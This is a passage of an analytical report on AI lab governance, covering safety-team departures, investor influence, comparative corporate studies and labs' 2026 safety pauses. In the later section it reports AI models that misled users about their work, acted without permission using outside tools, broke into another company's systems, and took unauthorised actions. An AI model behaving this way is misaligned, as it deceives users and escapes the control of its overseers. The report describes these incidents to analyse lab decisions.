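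Leike's timing suggests that things got worse after the November 2023 crisis. Sutskever had seemed to disappear once Altman returned (Fortune, 2024), so the team had lost its most senior advocate. But Leike also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, which suggests that the conflict began before the crisis.

OpenAI closed the team that week and moved its work into other research groups. The company told Bloomberg that integrating the work more deeply across its research would help it meet its safety goals. Altman agreed with Leike that there was "a lot more to do" and promised to do it.

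Other researchers left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He said that people were "individually giving up" and had not coordinated their departures. His numbers are estimates from a critic who had already left, but ordinary turnover does not easily explain a drop of almost half.

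### The merger of safety and research in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety work several more times. In February 2026 it closed another team, Mission Alignment, and called the decision a routine reorganisation. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became chief futurist and then resigned in July, according to Gizmodo.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, announced his departure in the same week as Achiam. OpenAI had just put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment research and became vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

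Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and the time between releases had shrunk. The merger makes some sense, because when a company trains a new model every few weeks, safety staff who work beside the researchers can find problems earlier than a separate team that receives the finished model. Glaese's background in alignment also makes her a more reassuring choice than a product manager would have been.

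But the memo treats the faster schedule as given and reorganises safety to fit it. A head of safety who reports to a research executive may also find it harder to say that the research is moving too fast. Still, the merger did not leave the safety team powerless. Two months later, Jain said publicly that a model had fallen short of the company's standards, and OpenAI shelved it.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports the further departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year. Axios gives no reason for either departure, and people also leave for good pay at rivals or because they are tired.

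Altman was chief executive when OpenAI made the 20% promise, when it closed Leike's team and when it merged safety into research, so a change of leader can't explain these changes. Competition and Altman's own priorities explain them better. The 2023 crisis mattered because several people who might have resisted lost their positions, and because later directors had seen what happened to a board that dismissed Altman.

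### Inflection's move to Microsoft

In March 2024 Microsoft used much the same method at Inflection, a start-up in which it was already a leading investor. It hired most of the 70 or so employees and two of the three founders, Karén Simonyan and Mustafa Suleyman, who had also co-founded DeepMind. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors.

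Before the deal, Inflection trained its own large models and offered the public a friendly chatbot called Pi. Afterwards, a new chief executive, Sean White, turned the remaining company into a supplier of AI tools for businesses, and it stopped competing to build the most capable models.

The CMA treated the hiring as a merger but cleared it. It found that Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbots, and that Inflection had been unable to increase its user numbers much or sustain them.

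Microsoft's offer was the immediate cause of the change at Inflection, and a purely financial investor could not have made such an offer. This is the clearest case of a strategic investor ending a lab's independence. But nobody forced Suleyman to accept, and even without the offer, Inflection had so few users and so little income that it would probably have had to sell itself or change its business soon.

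The deal also makes Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff look more serious in hindsight. Some commentators had wondered whether Microsoft could absorb a whole lab within days, and four months later it did so with a smaller one.

### Stability AI's shortage of cash

Stability AI, a London company, became famous in 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and modify. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024. He said he wanted to work on decentralised AI, in which no single company controls the technology.

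Stability AI was short of money in early 2024. Bloomberg had reported in November 2023 that an investor, Coatue, had urged chief executive Emad Mostaque to resign over the company's finances, and several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had just left. In June 2024 a group that included Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, invested in the company. Parker became chairman, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run a visual effects company, became chief executive. The Information reported that suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt as part of the rescue.

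Stability kept publishing downloadable models after Mostaque left, but it focused more on tools for film, music and advertising. In December 2023, while he was still in charge, it had already begun charging companies for commercial use of its newest models. The shortage of cash probably caused both the commercial shift and his departure.

This supports the prediction that investors gain power when a lab runs short of money. It is weaker evidence about strategic investors, because Coatue is a financial firm and any funder would have worried about unpaid bills. Mostaque said that he still held a majority of the votes when he resigned. If so, his formal control was not enough to find someone to pay for the chips.

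### Meta's turn away from open research

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Meta and controls a majority of its shareholder votes, reorganised the company's AI work in June 2025. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Meta had been the leading American advocate of open AI. Its research group FAIR published widely, and the company let outsiders download its Llama models. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the team that Wang ran directly. The next month, FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, announced that he was leaving to start a company. When the new division released its first major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Meta did not let outsiders download it.

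Wang's arrival coincided with this change, but he was probably not its main cause. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, before Meta hired him, and the head of FAIR announced her departure that month. Zuckerberg had also said in 2024 that Meta would stop releasing models openly if their abilities made that irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open.

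Competition is the most likely explanation, but Zuckerberg decided how Meta would respond. No outside investor or supplier could have forced him into the decision. As at Google DeepMind in 2026, the owner chose a leader to carry out a change that had already begun.

### The cases side by side

| Lab and date | Who caused the change | Before | After | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The board dismissed Altman; staff and investors brought him back | A board willing to overrule Altman; a separate team for long-term safety | A new board; OpenAI closed the team within six months | Competition and Altman's own priorities, with fewer opponents inside |
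| Inflection, March 2024 | Microsoft, with the founders' agreement | Its own large models and a public chatbot | AI tools for businesses | Weak user growth and an offer from a strategic investor |
| Stability AI, March 2024 | Mostaque resigned, under pressure from an investor | Open image models, with charges for commercial use from December 2023 | Open models continued, with more tools for media companies | Shortage of cash |
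| Meta, June 2025 | Zuckerberg | Open models and broad research | A closed flagship model and a smaller research group | Competition |

Microsoft was the only strategic investor that played a large part in any of these changes. At both OpenAI and Inflection, its power came from being able to hire the lab's staff. Legal limits on an investor's votes did not restrict that power, because employees are free to leave.

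### Why the cases can't settle the question

Four cases are too few to show a pattern, especially when each has its own explanation. Labs also change direction often, whoever leads them. If a typical lab made a large shift in about half of all years, a large shift would be expected to follow two of these four leadership changes within a year by chance alone.

The cases are also famous because they were dramatic. Far fewer people remember that OpenAI replaced its chief scientist in May 2024 or that Murati left as chief technology officer that September. If most leadership changes have little effect, a list drawn from headlines would not show that.

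Timing is also misleading because companies often replace leaders when priorities are already changing, or when something has gone wrong that would force a change anyway. Meta hired Wang after Llama 4 had disappointed developers, and Stability AI lost its founder when it couldn't pay its bills. In both cases the new leader arrived just before changes that another person might have made too.

A fairer test would compare labs that changed their leader with similar labs that did not. OpenAI after 2023 comes closest to a comparison case. It kept the same chief executive, yet its safety teams went through repeated upheaval. Anthropic has had one chief executive since its founding, so its rules for choosing a successor remain untested.

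## Studies of investors, new chief executives and missions in other companies

Outside AI, economists can compare hundreds of companies that changed their chief executive, or took money from a larger company, with similar companies that did not. None of these studies measured safety work. Most measured spending, growth, survival or contract terms, so they are better evidence of how investors and new leaders affect a company in general than of whether it keeps a promise to be careful.

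### Whether managers have a style of their own

If new leaders change the companies they run, the same person should have similar effects on each one. Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tested this in *Managing with Style* by following just over 500 executives who had worked for at least three years at each of two or more large American companies. The study covered about 600 companies between 1969 and 1999. The method only works with executives who moved, because if a company spends heavily on research under someone who never works anywhere else, nobody can tell whether the spending is due to the person or the company.

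Their model explains each company's decisions in a given year as a sum:

decision = company effect + year effect + current finances + manager effects + unexplained remainder

Adding manager effects to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, and from 78% to 83% for research spending. Executives also seemed to keep their habits when they changed companies. Each unit of research spending above the model's prediction at an executive's first company was associated with an extra 0.65 units at the second. When Bertrand and Schoar pretended that each executive had joined the second company three years earlier, that figure fell to 0.09, so most of the change came after the executive arrived.

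Later work has weakened this evidence that leaders matter. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to reproduce the results and generally found smaller effects. They then randomised the managers' periods at their companies, so that the data no longer reflected who had been in charge, and the estimated manager effects were about as strong as before. One likely reason is that a company's spending drifts over several years for many reasons, and a model that assigns each manager a block of years will count that drift as the manager's effect.

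In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) also followed executives as they moved between companies. They found that managers differ, too, in how exposed their companies are to market-wide risks. Their result may be open to the same objection because they used the same general approach.

### Changes of leader that the board did not choose

Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured cause and effect, because companies don't appoint executives at random. If a board that already wants more sales and less research replaces a scientist with a salesperson, the salesperson appears to have caused a change that the board would have made anyway.

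*Managers with and without Style*, by Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), examines departures unrelated to the company's plans, such as a chief executive's death. If new leaders impose their own preferences, a company's policies should change more than usual after these departures, since a successor will rarely share all of a predecessor's tastes. In a large sample of listed companies, policies changed no more than usual. They changed unusually sharply only after departures connected with the company's circumstances, such as a dismissal.

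Fee and colleagues did not conclude that leaders are interchangeable. The changes were larger when a company could probably draw on a deeper pool of candidates, which suggests that boards look for, and get, someone with the style they want. After an unplanned vacancy, a board that is happy with the company's direction presumably looks for someone who will continue it.

For an AI lab, who chooses the new leader therefore matters more than the change of leader itself. A lab whose chief executive leaves unexpectedly should stay on much the same course if the people filling the vacancy want it to. If an owner has already decided on a new direction, changing the leader is one way to carry it out, as Google's choice of Kavukcuoglu seems to have been. Bertrand and Schoar's evidence comes entirely from executives who moved between companies, so it doesn't cover his internal promotion.

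### Founders

Founders may matter more than the professional managers of large listed companies. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs, which no investor or board had chosen either. The losses were large and lasting, with sales about 60% lower on average among the larger start-ups. The cause seemed to be the loss of that particular person, not the disruption of a handover. OpenAI and Anthropic are still led by co-founders but employ thousands of people, so the effect of losing one would probably lie between the results for start-ups and those for large listed companies.

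Investors sometimes remove founders. In simple comparisons, start-ups that replace a founder do worse afterwards, but this may only mean that investors step in when a company is already in trouble. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) used changes in state laws to isolate the effect of replacing a founder. Between 1995 and 2016, 14 American states changed their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. The changes made it easier or harder for start-ups to recruit an experienced outsider, whether or not they were doing well. With this method, replacing a founder seemed to improve performance.

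The method assumes that the laws affected start-ups only through the supply of executives, which is debatable because the same laws also affect whether a start-up can keep its engineers. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021), a study of 4,172 Danish start-ups, found more mixed results. Companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

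Neither study shows whether the companies kept their original purpose. An investor may remove a founder because the founder refuses to drop an expensive commitment. If the company then drops it and grows faster, the replacement would be a success by these measures.

### What research companies gave up for money

Biotechnology offers the closest match to a lab and its strategic investors. A small company with a promising drug often can't afford to finish developing it, so a large pharmaceutical company pays for the work in exchange for rights over the drug. Lerner and Merges (1998) examined 200 such alliances from 1980 to 1995 in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, including some between two biotechnology companies. For each alliance, they counted how many of 25 possible control rights went to the paying company, including the rights to manage clinical trials, shelve a project and take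 a board seat.

The more money the research company had, the fewer rights it gave away. In one version of their model, a company with almost no equity of its own gave up nearly 10 of the 25 rights, and each extra $1 billion of equity (in 1995 dollars) reduced the number by about 11.5. Few of the companies were anywhere near that large, so a smaller difference is more realistic:

$100 million of extra equity: 0.1 × 11.5 ≈ 1.2 fewer rights for the partner

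The relationship held when Lerner and Merges allowed for the year of each deal, but the model explained only about 5% of the differences between deals, so factors other than money mattered a great deal.

Some of the rights directly affected research. Most partners could shelve projects. Of those partners, a third could also delay the research company's publications and 17% could suppress them. None of the published terms between AI labs and their investors gives investors that much control over research.

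Among research companies with few financial resources, those with more patents related to the project gave up more rights, while among richer companies, those with more such patents gave up fewer. A lab that leads its rivals technically but is running out of cash might therefore attract an investor who wants more control.

Three of the deals show how this worked in practice:

- ALZA, which developed ways of delivering drugs, had little more than $1 million in the bank when it signed with the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy in 1978, and it was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. Ciba-Geigy got eight of the eleven board seats, 80% of the votes and the power to block alliances with anyone else.
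- ImmuLogic, which worked on allergy drugs, feared that a partner would drag out negotiations until it was nearly out of money. It listed on the stock market in May 1991 and signed an alliance that December, keeping an equal say in planning how to market its drugs in the United States.
- Repligen wanted to keep control of manufacturing in its 1992 alliance with Eli Lilly, and accepted a lower royalty in return.

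Ciba-Geigy's victory was incomplete. ALZA's researchers went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, and in 1981 the company gave up and sold its shares back. This illustrates Aghion and Tirole's distinction between the right to decide and actual control. Like ImmuLogic, Anthropic strengthened its bargaining position by listing on the stock market.

Small biotechnology companies appear to rely more on corporate partners when stock market investors are reluctant to fund them, according to *Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003). An earlier version (Lerner and Tsai, 2000) found that deals signed in those periods that gave the partner most of the control were significantly less successful than other alliances. The companies and their partners were also especially likely to renegotiate these deals if the market improved.

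So investors can gain control because a company is short of money, even when their control is bad for the project. But the company's loss of control need not be permanent, as OpenAI's renegotiations with Microsoft also suggest.

### Start-ups that take money from large companies

Start-ups often know that a corporate investor may take their ideas. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examined when they accept corporate money despite that risk. It covered 701 technology start-ups in five industries between 1979 and 2003. All of them could raise money from professional investors, and 55% took corporate money at least once.

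Start-ups took corporate money mainly when they needed a lot of money. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount they needed (a sizeable but not extreme difference) raised the probability of taking it by 10%. The same increase in their need for manufacturing raised the probability by 4%. Start-ups were also more likely to accept corporate money in later funding rounds, when they had finished products and settled plans, and in industries where trade secrets gave good protection. Stronger patents made no clear difference. The study doesn't cover what the investors did afterwards.

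Some corporate investors told Katila and colleagues that they preferred not to have a board seat, because a director has a legal duty to the start-up that might conflict with their own company's interests. A former head of the venture arm of Sun, a computer company, said that the two sides' interests were "seldom, if ever, aligned". Amazon and Google have no seats on Anthropic's board, which limits their power over it, but without a director's duty to Anthropic they are also freer to put their own interests first.

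### Acquirers that end projects

An owner can stop a project altogether, which an outside investor usually cannot do. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for this in the drug industry, following more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies for about 25 years, before and after any sale. The study counted a project as overlapping if it treated the same kind of disease in the same way as one of the buyer's own drugs or projects.

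Acquired drug projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in a given year if the buyer already had something similar than if it did not. Before the sales, the two groups had developed at about the same rate. The drop was concentrated in markets with few competitors, where the buyer had the most to lose from a new drug. Questcor, for example, had a monopoly on one type of hormone drug. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a rival product, Synacthen, and did not develop it.

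The result also held for companies with only one drug, which suggests that buyers were not simply dropping their weakest projects. The buyers also didn't seem to want the staff, since only 22% of the inventors ended up working for them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions were meant to end a competing project, a small share but large enough to matter.

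The motive to buy a competitor and close it is probably weaker in AI, because several labs are building similar models and the buyer would still face the others. The drug study is more relevant to particular research projects inside a lab that a larger company owns, especially if their success would hurt one of the owner's products.

### Companies that foundations own

Foundations are the controlling owners of several large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and three co-authors, compared such companies with others in Denmark. The foundation-owned companies kept the same owner for longer, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. In 2004, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies listed on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed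 no worse than other listed companies.

The stability of foundation-owned companies suggests that having an owner without private shareholders does not ruin a business, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a company to keep a purpose other than profit. But founders tend to hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so some of that stability may predate the foundation's ownership. Survival is also a poor measure of whether a company has kept its mission, because a brewer can last for a century without facing a choice as expensive as delaying an AI model that customers want.

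### Ben & Jerry's

The American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had unusually strong written protection for its social mission. The deal included these safeguards when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, as Inklebarger (2026) notes in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*. An independent board, whose members could choose their own successors, was responsible for the mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, but had to consult the board on that choice.

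Ben & Jerry's and Unilever clashed publicly in 2021, when the Ben & Jerry's board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever got around the decision the next year by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's sued and then settled. In November 2024 it sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking its statements about Gaza. In March 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had decided to remove Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the social mission, and had not consulted the board as the companies' agreement required. Unilever denied silencing Ben & Jerry's.

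Unilever has since separated its ice cream business into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's. In August 2026 a federal judge threw out major parts of the lawsuit, Stempel (2026) reported in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. Claims about payments and governance survived. By then the plaintiffs were former directors, according to Mishra (2026) in *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*.

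In June, Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen said that Magnum was destroying the brand's future by stopping it from criticising President Trump. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*, 2026). In September, Magnum accused the board's former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). If the accusation is true, Magnum had a non-political reason to want new directors.

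Harvey (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* that the company's charitable foundation warned its operations were at risk unless Magnum restored its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to paying. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that, soon after the ruling, the company appointed three new independent directors with experience in fields such as civil rights and free speech. It is too early to tell whether they will defy Magnum.

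The protection did have some effect. It lasted two decades without a lawsuit, and it gave the directors a contract they could sue under. But Unilever still had the assets, the budget and the power to appoint the chief executive, and it could use all three without rewriting the agreement. Such an agreement is tested only when the mission conflicts with the owner's interests. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen described the dispute as being about whether the company would take stands "that not everybody agrees with".

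Google DeepMind is the closest parallel among the AI labs because it also has an owner. But its founders did not get the autonomy they sought, so it has fewer rights to enforce than the ice cream maker's directors had. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a stronger position because they have no corporate owner.

### How AI labs differ

The link between cash and control probably applies best to AI labs, because it comes from bargaining rather than anything specific to the drug industry. ALZA's crisis involved a few million dollars, which many investors could have supplied. Only a handful of companies can supply tens of billions of dollars or the chips to go with them, so a lab in trouble would have fewer possible funders. Labs' need for capital also makes the Danish companies a poor guide, because those companies borrow little and can wait.

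AI labs are harder to control than drug companies because their staff are scarce. A pharmaceutical company that buys a patent keeps it even if the inventors leave, but if a company buys a lab and closes its best projects, the researchers may take what they know to a rival. Their mobility can also help an investor, as it helped Microsoft at Inflection.

Cloud companies that supply a lab and compete with it also have more ways to learn about it than most of the investors in these studies had. The start-ups Katila studied protected themselves by keeping secrets and by waiting until their products were finished before taking the investment. Secrecy is harder for a lab whose investor runs its data centres and, as the FTC found, may see its sensitive information. A lab also can't put off the investment, because it needs the chips before it has a product. On this point, the older studies probably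 understate how exposed an AI lab is.

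## Decisions in which a lab's mission and its income conflicted

Since 2025, AI labs have faced several expensive choices of a kind the studies of other companies did not measure. How much can be learned from each choice depends on what the lab actually gave up, what its investors wanted and whether it had other reasons for its decision.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In the summer of 2026, after two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to make its own systems more secure, and held back a larger training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a further reason: early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging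 Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute. Heath (2026) explained that the 20% applies only to the compute that OpenAI monitors, which is less than its total internal use.

In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model wrote better than its predecessors and could finish more difficult tasks without help. But it behaved worse than they did in two ways. It sometimes misled users about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI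 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

OpenAI lost a few weeks of selling a better model because of the decision. By 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second among all models. OpenAI may also have had little capacity for new customers, which would have reduced what it lost by postponing the launch. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in early September that heavy use of the existing Astra model had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

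No published account says an investor pressed OpenAI to release the model or to delay it. A lab with neutral funding would probably have made the same choice, because businesses would soon stop paying for a model that lies about the work it has done. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's safety staff could stop a launch that was only days or weeks away, but weaker evidence that the company would put safety above income, since releasing the model might have hurt both.

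### Anthropic's training delay and release pause

Anthropic at first declined to slow down, insisting days before OpenAI's announcement in August that its safety measures were solid enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it paused some training too, because Claude had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the labs' pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

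Anthropic went further on 30 November, ten days after its flotation closed, when Dario Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model until it had tested that model further. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quoted him as wanting Anthropic to hold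 itself "to a higher standard of safety".

The delay may do little to slow AI development. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover some "but far from all" of the lost time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project were more sceptical. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but the group's median estimate was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days.

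Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this rule into the AI Futures Project's model and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two estimates are not directly comparable because they concern different milestones, but the wait applies to every new model, whereas the training delay happens once. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days far too short. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

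These estimates measure the benefit to safety, not the cost to Anthropic. The company kept selling all its existing models, including four released since September. It could also use the chips set aside for pretraining to serve customers in the meantime, which would help because it had been short of capacity. The release pause and the loss of more than 100 engineers from model development probably cost more than the training delay, though how much more depends on how long they last.

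Anthropic's shareholders did not seem to mind the delay. Heath had written in August that it was hard not to imagine a strong market reaction if a listed lab slowed down as OpenAI had. When Anthropic delayed its next model, its shares rose roughly 7% at the opening, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The rise may have had another cause, since Nolan also described rumours that weekend of a code-breaking advance at Anthropic. But if buyers did welcome the delay, announcing it did not sacrifice shareholders' interests. Announcing it before the share sale would have been braver, because nobody yet knew how the market would react.

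Neither Amazon nor Google is known to have urged or opposed the delay. Both profit from Anthropic's growth, but a six-week delay is short compared with contracts that run into the 2030s. Public criticism could also explain the decision. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the flotation, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. An industry-wide slowdown would protect that lead, but a delay by Anthropic alone puts it at risk, so Karpf's point applies better to Amodei's proposals for legislation than to what the company did in November.

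### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic took a much larger risk in early 2026, when it refused terms the US military demanded. It had been the first of the leading labs to work with classified information, through a supply deal with Amazon. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, traced the conflict to at least early December 2025. Anthropic insisted on explicit exceptions for the surveillance of American citizens and for autonomous weapons. Defence officials replied that the exceptions were unnecessary because both were already illegal.

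The disagreement mattered even if the officials were right about the law. Under "all lawful uses", the government's lawyers would decide what was lawful, and the limits would change whenever the law did. With written exceptions, Anthropic could enforce the limits through its contract.

#### The supply-chain designation

The talks broke down in late February. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models within six months, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that designation for companies from hostile countries, according to Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026). The government also ended Anthropic's $200 million defence contract. The Pentagon formally notified the company of the designation on 4 March.

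OpenAI agreed to a classified deal with the Pentagon on the same day as Trump's order. Sam Altman said the deal prohibited the same two uses and that the department already reflected those principles "in law and policy". The protection is weaker than what Anthropic wanted if it rests mainly on existing law. If OpenAI did obtain the same limits, bad relations between Amodei and the administration may be as good an explanation for the breakdown as principle.

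Hegseth said that every government contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business. The formal notice was narrower. Amodei told reporters that it covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts (Fortune, 2026). He also argued that the law the Pentagon invoked was too narrow to affect the rest of Anthropic's business, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*.

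Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. By then, Anthropic had kept its two limits for six months despite the threat of losing customers, though it had also tried to reach a new agreement with the Pentagon. Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated those talks.

#### What the investors did

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had an unusually good opportunity to help Anthropic when he met Hegseth. Two people briefed on the meeting told Albergotti that Anthropic came up and that Jassy declined to take its side. Amazon sells cloud services to the government, so it had its own business to protect, a conflict that an investor such as a pension fund would not have had.

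Amazon lent some support through a trade body, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members also include Nvidia. The council expressed concern about the designation in a letter that did not name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Jassy also discussed the dispute with Amodei, though Reuters did not learn what he advised.

The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were also in touch with Anthropic's executives, and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors approached their contacts in the Trump administration. They told Anthropic they supported it but wanted a settlement, and some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonised officials he should have cultivated. One person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". None of the people Reuters quoted said an investor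 had asked Anthropic to give up either limit. Some investors thought Amodei could not be seen to give in, because his stance had won over employees and customers.

Other investors said nothing in public, which is hard to interpret. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make things worse, and another said that Anthropic had asked for silence.

After the designation became official, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to defence, CNN reported. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces, so the designation would have done far more damage if they had dropped Claude out of caution. In March, Microsoft also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the designation.

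Google's position was more complicated because it accepted the Pentagon's terms for Gemini in April. A shareholder that also competes with a lab can gain the customers the lab turns away, so it may be less eager to see the dispute settled. No published account suggests that Google acted on that interest.

#### What the refusal cost

The lost contract was small. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year in early March, so even if the whole $200 million had been due within a year, it would have been about 1% of that:

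$0.2 billion / $19 billion ≈ 1%

The threat to its other sales was far more serious. Business customers supplied about 80% of revenue, or roughly $15 billion a year, and Anthropic could not know how many would leave to stay on good terms with the government. The publicity turned out to help. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and annualised revenue was up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier. Amodei could hardly have counted on that when he refused. He also refused before the flotation, when Anthropic still needed investors to buy its shares.

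Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence so far that a lab will risk a great deal for its stated principles, because Anthropic defied its own government, which was also a customer. It is weaker evidence of independence from investors. Anthropic's investors wanted the dispute to end, and Anthropic did not end it on the Pentagon's terms, but its financial investors wanted a settlement at least as much as its strategic investors did. Nobody has shown that Amazon or Google threatened to withhold chips or money, and Anthropic's main suppliers kept supplying it.

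### Money from the Gulf states

In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The previous year, the company had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares. Amodei had also argued that democracies needed to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI.

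He acknowledged in the memo that the investment would probably enrich dictators and called this a real downside. But he thought that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the rule that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round that September.

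In the memo, Amodei was unusually candid about the influence investors can have without votes. He wanted purely financial investments and still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf. He worried that the prospect of money in later rounds would give the investors "soft power" and make their other requests harder to resist. He proposed to take what they offered without such conditions and refuse if they asked for more. Resource dependence theory predicts this kind of pressure, and Amodei expected it before the investors had asked for anything.

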